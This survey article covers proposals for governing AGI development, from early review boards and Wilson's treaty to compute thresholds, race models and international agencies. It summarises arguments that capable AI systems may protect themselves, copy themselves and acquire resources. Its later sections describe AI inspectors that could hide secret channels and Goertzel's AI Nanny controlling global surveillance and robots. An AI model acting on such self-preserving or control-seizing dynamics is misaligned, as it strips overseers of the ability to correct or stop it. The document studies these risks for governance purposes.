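# Early proposals for governing the development of AGI, and how they were meant to lead to global regulation

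## What the proposals set out to control

Proposals for governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are plans for deciding who may build AI systems as capable as people, how fast, and on what terms. A few researchers began publishing them soon after 2000, when most of the field thought such systems were a long way off. AI companies, campaigners and governments later made proposals of their own. The proposed measures include boards of experts with power to forbid dangerous research, licences for developers, limits on computing power, shared access to chips, and a single laboratory run by many states. Many of the people behind these proposals thought that an arrangement begun by one country, one company or a few allies could spread until it bound every state able to build such systems, but no arrangement had done so by December 2026.

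### AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ on where to draw the line. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the early literature, emphasizes breadth. It describes an AGI as performing at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it, whereas a "narrow" system can only do something specific, such as play chess or do arithmetic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses an economic test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and measures ten equally weighted abilities with tests borrowed from human psychology. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored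 57%, but both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It differs from AGI in level of ability, not only in breadth. Musser illustrates the distinction between level and breadth in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate.

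These differences matter to anyone drafting a rule. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people would probably look back on about this time, and perhaps on the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, as when AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with special software, and 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The foundation behind the test said that it was not calling the model AGI. Later that month President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though the order kept the existing legal definition, as Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out. If a treaty had banned "AGI" without defining it, lawyers could now argue just as easily that OpenAI had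 broken it as that nobody had.

Partly for this reason, many later authors write instead about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Governments did the same in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. Officials can apply that definition without settling what intelligence is. But the frontier moves, so a model can fall behind it within a year without becoming any less dangerous.

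### Four harms

The first concern in the early literature was loss of control, the worry that an AGI might act in ways its makers never intended, even if its owners meant well. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the argument to the researchers Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system cannot pursue its goal once someone switches it off. So even without malice, a capable system with nearly any goal has reason to protect itself, copy itself and acquire resources, whatever the effect on people.

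Not everyone accepted that AGI would be dangerous. The physicist David Deutsch held that human minds are already universal reasoners and that computers could at best speed up their reasoning. Others thought that machines would have no particular motive to act against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that an AGI need not be cleverer than people to be dangerous, since it could copy itself and coordinate with its copies better than humans coordinate with each other.

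Misuse is the second harm, and the one governments find easiest to discuss. The signatories at Bletchley singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Rivals might go to war over AGI. If it gave its owners overwhelming military power, as some early authors expected, a state that saw a competitor about to build it would have reason to hurry, and perhaps to strike first. OpenAI's Charter describes a milder form of this worry, a race late in development that leaves no time for safety precautions. The last harm is concentration of power. A company, a government or a faction might use AGI to put itself beyond anyone's control.

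Remedies for one of these harms can worsen another. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that one international facility should hold a monopoly on advanced AI. That would end the race but put the most powerful technology in the world in one institution. How an author ranks the four harms largely explains which remedy the author prefers.

Sotala and Yampolskiy add that making only some AGIs safe does not help much unless a proposal also ensures that nearly all the others are safe or are prevented from doing serious damage. This condition pushes all these schemes towards global reach, because a law that binds one country's laboratories cannot meet it alone.

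### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by passing vast amounts of data through it and adjusting the parameters after each error. To do this they need data, algorithms (the design of the network and the method of training), compute (the computing power used to train or run AI, and the chips that supply it), skilled people and money.

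An authority might intervene at any of these points. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rated the inputs and the resulting trained model on four properties that make something governable.

| | Can outsiders detect it? | Can an authority deny access? | Can anyone measure it? | Do few suppliers control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
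| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Researchers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is the easiest input to control because chips are physical objects. Capacity that one developer is using is unavailable to others. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide, though a determined state might put one underground. In early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

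Data and algorithms are hard to control because, once they are published, anyone can copy them almost for free. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers are few enough that where they work matters, and governments can influence this through visas and funding, though civil liberties rightly limit how far they can go. Researchers can also exert control themselves by refusing to work on a project, and protests by Google's staff led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a defence contract. Funding is the bluntest means of control. Funders can decline to pay for research, and some of the early proposals for review boards included limits on funding. In early 2024 a frontier training run often cost tens of millions of dollars and a large data centre up to several billion, so cost alone kept most organisations out.

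The bottom row of the table shows why so many proposals apply before training rather than after. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, but a thief who has copied its parameters can run it on far fewer, and nobody can then reliably find all the copies.

### Measuring a training run

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure the speed of hardware in operations per second (FLOP/s). A draft rule that confuses the two units regulates hardware speed when it is meant to regulate the size of training runs, or the reverse.

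For the usual kind of language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, four more. Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and a training text of 2 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹²):

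6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An inspector could reach the same figure from the hardware, without seeing the model. Suppose 2,000 chips each have a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieve 40% of it in practice. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and need about 17 days for the run. If a company declared a run of this size but kept those chips busy for six months, it would have to explain the extra time.

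A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies, such as a reporting duty, a licence requirement or a ban. The model in the example would cross the thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP in three of the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare. It would fall well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report. That order also required companies to declare any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

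Compute remains a proxy for the capabilities regulators care about. Using more of it has reliably produced more capable models, but nobody can tell from the total whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the models that fall under any fixed threshold become more capable over time.

### Models borrowed from other technologies

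Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, a physical ingredient that inspectors can count and suppliers can withhold. The comparison is an old habit in this literature. Its authors took most of their institutional models from nuclear energy, and the rest from physics and satellites:

- The nuclear plans of 1946 would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority.
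- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons.
- Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states renounce nuclear weapons and receive access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.
- CERN, near Geneva, is a particle physics laboratory that its member states pay for and govern together.
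- Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium whose members jointly owned a system of communications satellites.

### Five questions for every proposal

The proposals differ so much in form that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What does it restrict: a line of research, the sale of chips, the size of a training run, the release of a model, or ownership of the developer?
2. Who decides? The candidates include company boards, national regulators, panels of scientists and international agencies.
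3. How would anyone find a violation? Verification is the general name for the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement.
4. What follows a violation? The hardest case is breakout, when a party resumes forbidden development, secretly or openly, before the others can respond.
5. How does the scheme come to cover every state that could build frontier AI?

The fifth question needs two more terms. A global regime is a set of rules and institutions that binds all those states. A precursor is a national, private or small-group arrangement that its designers intend to extend into a global regime.

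Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes restricting large training runs and imports of advanced chips. National regulators would make the decisions, and an International AI Agency would certify that their rules are adequate. Reports on data centre use would help reveal violations. States without certification could not import advanced chips, which would give states that want them a reason to join. The plan depends mainly on this incentive, which lasts only while members control the supply, because a state that can make its own advanced chips loses little by staying out. Belfield expects the system to take years or decades to build but argues that the first steps, such as controls on chip exports, have already been taken.

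### From 2001 to 2026

Until about 2016, the proposals came from individual authors. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had written on superintelligent machines since 2001, called for international regulation in 2005 but gave little detail. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed the most detailed scheme, a treaty under which states would restrict or suspend research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI was unlikely to be regulated in the near future because mainstream academics did not consider it a serious threat.

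Between 2017 and 2022, companies made pledges and institutions began to form. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. In 2020, Canada, France and other governments set up the Global Partnership on AI, a forum with no power over developers. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. It did this for strategic advantage rather than to make AGI safe, but many later proposals would also rely on controlling access to chips.

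ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and in March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Ho and colleagues set out four possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023): one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and monitor compliance, one to develop and distribute advanced AI, and one to do safety research. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of an AI agency like the IAEA. The US issued its order on reporting on 30 October, and on 1 November representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park with the European Union. Also in November, Miotti and Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft text for a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of compute.

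From 2024 on, treaty proposals and government action often went in opposite directions. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. President Trump revoked the US reporting order in January 2025, and weeks later the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which a network of national safety institutes could pause development, while Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), described a "pause button" that would work partly through controls on the hardware itself. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. OpenAI rewrote its principles in April 2026, which heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), interpreted as a shift in focus from a future AGI to present questions of power. OpenAI says in *Our principles* that it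 expects periods in which it will have to work with governments, international agencies and rival AGI projects before going further.

The international schemes had made less progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a technical review from April 2026, describes them as either concepts or in early negotiation. It also finds that they depend on tools not yet good enough for governments to rely on, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

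## Why one careful developer was thought not to be enough

A developer that takes every precaution protects nobody if a careless rival finishes first. Precautions also take time, so the careful developer is more likely to lose the race. Almost every proposal for governing AGI tries to solve this problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents it in a short mathematical model, which later authors have extended and disputed.

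### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

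A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. The laggard can do one of two things:

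- It can let the leader win, for an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ.

The laggard gains nothing by overtaking as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

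With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.2, but its payoff would then be about 0.2, the same as if it stayed behind.

If the leader instead insisted on complete safety, the laggard could win with safety of just under 0.8. The leader could regain the lead by reducing its precautions slightly, the laggard would reduce its own again, and so on until the leader's safety reached 0.4. Neither developer in this example wants a disaster or underestimates the risk.

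If the leader could irrevocably commit to complete safety, the laggard would win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. But if a third team were close behind the laggard, those two would compete by lowering their safety levels.

A rule that required both teams to take full precautions would work much better. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1. The laggard's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so both should welcome the rule. But the rule would need enforcement, because the laggard could raise its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.8 by breaking it while the leader kept it.

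### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
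| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, which is a reason for teams to merge. But extra teams reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, and if capability affects the chance of winning far more than cutting corners on safety does. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

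Enmity always increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. A credible promise to share the benefits should also reduce enmity, since it makes losing less bad. In the worked example, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 1. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI addresses both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

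Armstrong and colleagues found that openness can make a race more dangerous, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for inspections. But when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners gains a lot, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended openness in some situations and secrecy in others, while conceding that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

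The safest situation is one in which developers do not know their own capability, but nobody can arrange that. AI researchers were close to it in 2013, because they did not know how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers who expect more compute to bring better models know much more about their own capability.

### If a small lead does not guarantee victory

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, traced the finding about information to a strong assumption. In the 2013 model the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory. They made the outcome partly a matter of luck, with a parameter m, which they call decisiveness:

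chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A score lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 98% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one by Armstrong and colleagues.

In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with two bitterly hostile states, knowing each other's capabilities rather than only their own raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it when m is below that. Cutting corners helps a state less when luck matters, and states that discover a wide gap between them have less reason to do it. So whether openness helps depends partly on the technology. It is more likely to backfire if everyone knows that the largest training run will win than if progress depends on unpredictable discoveries.

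The paper's historical cases fit this account. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments thought success was much more certain, and they spent heavily to speed up the work. The first test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had made look improbable. The paper also contrasts Sputnik, which revealed a close race and made the United States hurry, with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race. But it offers only one case for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private knowledge, which is enough to illustrate the model but not to test it.

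Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each developer bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If that is right, a rule that binds only the leading developer leaves out the developers most tempted to neglect safety.

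In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms race when that danger is low. When it is high, fear of disaster can hold them both back without a regulator, and at intermediate levels either racing or restraint can last. Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that hides new capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds. This is a reason for openness about what companies have built but not yet released.

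There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. Players in a stylised game are a weak guide to how governments would act, but the results suggest that risk-taking does not depend only on temperament.

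### Does safety only slow a developer down?

In the 2013 model, precautions bring a team nothing until the race is over. Real companies sell products during the race, and customers may prefer safe ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally led the sellers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier could still spend too little, because part of the benefit went to others. This is only partly reassuring, since the supplier is the company that would be building AGI. Customers are also more likely to notice the harms in question, such as toxic output and misinformation, than a slowly growing risk of losing control.

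A regulator could change the incentives directly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared three laboratories racing for a commercial prize with the same laboratories under a shared limit on capability research. The calculation covers the period from when AI automates the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses top human experts in every field.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
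|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, so the table is useful for comparing arrangements but not for making predictions. The last row also requires nearly halting capability research, by cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%.

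Gan found that if one laboratory adopted the slow pace alone, its rivals would only partly slow down. He is also sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six leading AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits in September 2026, but no limit on speed. In his model, even making every laboratory raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% would cut the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories would respond by racing harder.

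### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, enmity is how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse disaster is than winning, so it need not involve hatred. A state that thought disaster vastly worse than defeat would have low enmity even towards a bitter rival, and would take more care.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used a similar idea to argue against racing to build superintelligence. They were answering Americans who wanted a national project to reach it before China. They accepted two of their opponents' premises: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argued that anyone who believes both has three reasons not to race.

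- Rivals would regard the project as a threat to their existence, because it could cancel their nuclear deterrent. They might attack the data centres before it was finished. A project of that size would be hard to hide, and if spies could steal its results, the lead would disappear anyway.
- An AI could overpower every other military only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave the least time for learning to control it.
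- The few people in charge of such a system would also have power over their own country. A project meant to defend democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, read as their text requires, are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same, and imperfect inspection could provide that much confidence.

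But those payoffs assume most of the conclusion, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give a counterexample. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. Restraint makes sense only if it makes the rival's restraint more likely.

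*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that governments are likely to hurry if they think the benefits of being first exceed the risks of hurrying. If they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad a catastrophe would have to be. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Put victory at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at some number below 0. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give three outcomes:

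- If catastrophe is no worse than −1.6, both states race.
- Between −1.6 and −8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- Below −8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

If the losing state still received 30% of the winner's benefits, the two thresholds would move to −0.8 and −5.9, so sharing the benefits makes a pause easier to reach here too. Doubts about how much the winner would gain have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that rivals could steal a leader's model and erase much of its lead. They accept that AI which rapidly improves AI could create a wide gap, but they expect the same process to raise the risk of losing control.

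Roussel and colleagues and the RAND paper both assume that the two states hold the same view of the danger, but real governments may disagree about it. In the example above, a government that valued catastrophe at −1 would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

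## Review boards, treaty limits on research, and AI systems as enforcers

In the race models, a rule that binds every developer makes them all safer, provided somebody can enforce it. Between 2004 and 2015, a handful of authors tried to design such a rule without knowing whether an AGI would need a supercomputer or only a good idea and a rented server. They had no reason to single out chips or training runs, so most proposed controlling research itself. A few concluded that no human agency could police research worldwide and that AI would have to do it.

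### Boards that could forbid a project

Richard Posner's 2004 plan covered catastrophic risks of every kind, not only AI. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, a new law would require scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal board for assessing catastrophic risks. The board would forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. Whoever listed the dangerous fields would decide which projects the board reviewed. Posner thought that dedicated work on the AGI problem could wait while people gathered more information, so AI might not have been on his list at first.

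Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed boards to assess possible AGI research, modeled on those used in medicine. Universities have institutional review boards, which must approve studies on human subjects before they begin. If one of the proposed boards classed a project as AGI research, it could supervise the work, limit its funding, or ban some or all of it. The proposed boards would also encourage safety research.

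The analogy with medical review is imperfect because an AGI board would have to predict what a program might become able to do, often before its developers knew. A medical committee reads a plan describing what the researchers will do to their volunteers.

The sociologist James Hughes (2007) wanted to license the machines instead of the projects. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at a conference on superhuman AI, he proposed that a machine mind should need a licence for any ability as dangerous as a weapon or a car. Accountable democratic governments would keep control of abilities comparable to bombs. He also wanted governments and security firms to extend their networks for detecting computer viruses to find and counter machine minds that had escaped or evolved by accident. He pointed out that governments already restricted some software across borders. Under the Wassenaar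 Arrangement of 1996, about 40 countries limited trade in supercomputers and cryptographic software.

### A treaty triggered by expert concern

Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), went much further into procedure. His treaty would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together, because he expected the three to merge and wanted to be able to add new technologies without negotiating again. He thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk. The process would run roughly as follows:

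1. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work register internationally, give notice of certain activities and open their records to inspectors.
2. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives reviews the technology.
3. If the experts find "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk exceeds an acceptable level, every member state must regulate the work, or even prohibit it until researchers know more.
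4. Supporters of the technology can continue only if they rebut the concern.
5. Member states can overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Wilson's threshold for action as a "reasonable level of concern". Wilson took his own wording from the European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a grave hazard before scientists are certain of it. Treaties differ greatly in how strongly they apply this principle. The UN climate convention says only that states should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone action, whereas Wilson wanted states to have a duty to act.

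He added a separate rule for risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The experts would identify steps to prevent an extremely bad worst case, however unlikely, and states would have to take those steps if they cost little. His example for AI was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controls weapons.

Wilson came to distrust ordinary courts, and scientists who assess their own work, because of the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Opponents who feared that it might create a black hole sued in several countries and lost everywhere, in the United States because the judges ruled that they had no standing. CERN's own physicists assessed the danger. Wilson proposed special science courts, or an international court open to citizens, that would have to consider minority scientific opinion. But the collider started up in 2008 without causing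 a catastrophe. With a low threshold for stopping research, experts could have acted on the minority's fears and delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson.

The treaty would also apply to individual researchers, through professional bodies modelled on bar associations that would punish misconduct and require scientists to report their colleagues. Another panel could make authors remove dangerous details from their publications, but would not suppress whole papers. Laboratories that broke safety rules would be fined, and governments would be liable for serious damage caused by laboratories they had failed to regulate.

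These penalties all apply to members of the treaty. A state that refused to join would have no obligations under it, even though Wilson knew that outsiders could defeat the treaty. He cited the physicist Richard Seed, who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning.

In an article for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Wilson and Seth Baum suggested a milder first step, a new international body to study the risks and benefits, much as the UN's climate panel had done before the climate treaties. The scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025 resembles this body. None of the schemes by Posner, Yampolskiy and Fox, or Wilson had become law by December 2026.

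### Why critics expected research controls to fail

A board cannot restrict AGI research unless it can recognise such research. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued that there was no clear division between AGI and narrow AI, and that every attempt to define one had failed. Wilson's experts could have judged each case separately, but then researchers would not have known in advance what the treaty forbade. Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that governments would restrict something so useful to so many industries because of a speculative danger. They thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. But by then, human-level AGI might arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

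Secrecy was a more serious problem. The legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller thought a state could hide an AGI project much more easily than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs large plants. Miller concluded that most states would probably cheat on a treaty. He also thought a state losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that advanced research usually needs heavy investment, which ordinary intelligence work might detect, but they accepted that AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons.

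Nobody had a good answer to the problem of countries that refused to join, and limits elsewhere would give those countries more reason to hurry. Carl Shulman, who later helped develop the 2013 race model, compared the problem with the control of nuclear weapons in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Shulman (2011) named three differences. A small lead in AI research might produce an enormous military advantage, the research itself could cause a catastrophic accident, and states would find it harder to check and enforce an agreement. States therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but an agreement is harder to reach. Mark Gubrud thought automation would make countries more self-reliant and so less willing to cooperate.

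If AGI research was easy to hide, a government would have to watch almost everyone with a computer. Mark Walker, who wrote about using surveillance against such risks, warned that people would sabotage a system that violated their privacy too much. He suggested equipment that would automatically remove images of people and transmit only signs of danger, such as pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this unworkable, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Dangerous code would also be harder to recognize than a bomb, since it looks much like any other code.

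McGinnis concluded from these difficulties that the government should instead leave AGI development unregulated and pay for research into making it safe. Funding requires no treaty or secret police, and officials can begin without deciding exactly what counts as AGI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested funding such work the way venture capitalists do, by backing promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

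But in a race, a careless developer would still gain by ignoring any safety method that slowed it down. Safety funding therefore works better alongside regulation than in place of it, and a government could use both review boards and funding to speed up safety work while slowing other research. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation on balance. They considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes and noted that states had successfully regulated many other technologies. They admitted not knowing which form of regulation would work, and warned that any rule might fail if researchers thought the fears behind it were overblown.

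### Inspectors that reveal only violations

States have long kept arms control inspectors out because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating will also see military and commercial secrets. Shulman thought AI might solve this problem. An AI inspector could have unlimited access to a country's laboratories and files, with its communications restricted so that it could report only violations.

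Suppose two states agree that the inspector may send one message a week, either "violation" or "no violation". In a year it can transmit at most 52 bits, about six letters of ordinary computer text, which is too little to contain a weapon design.

The idea is related to Shulman's argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which discussed programs that closely imitate human brains. He expected competition to favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that accepted its own deletion could examine everything, make its report and then be deleted, along with any secrets it had learned. Shulman thought such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but warned that they might override human values.

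Using a program as an inspector raises three practical difficulties. Both governments would have to trust the program, though whoever wrote it could have hidden a blind spot or a secret channel. A report of a violation without evidence would settle little, because the accused state would deny it and the other states would ask for the evidence that the program must withhold. And a program able to recognise secret AGI research might itself be close to AGI, in which case it would arrive too late to enforce a ban.

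Shulman also suggested a cruder use of AI, in which narrow systems or early AGIs would search the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs of forbidden work. This would make surveillance cheaper but no more acceptable. Hughes had already warned in 2007 that an international police force against dangerous AI would probably need powerful AI of its own, and he compared the people in charge of it to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield.

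### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed making the enforcer an AGI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Meanwhile, people would work out how to build a much more powerful AI safely.

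Goertzel wanted to program several limits into the system:

- It would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who believed that it had misunderstood its goals.
- It would give up control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

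The name comes from the last of these, since a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. Goertzel admitted that the 200-year figure was arbitrary. He thought people could wait out the other 180 years if they solved the problem after 20, or start the Nanny again if they had not solved it after 200. Either way, control would pass to another AI rather than back to people.

He called the idea odious but thought the alternatives were worse. He expected technology to keep advancing, ever smaller groups to become able to do ever greater damage, and human agencies to be too slow to prevent it. He also rejected a permanent ban on new technology. His argument depends most on the premise that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe AI that keeps improving itself.

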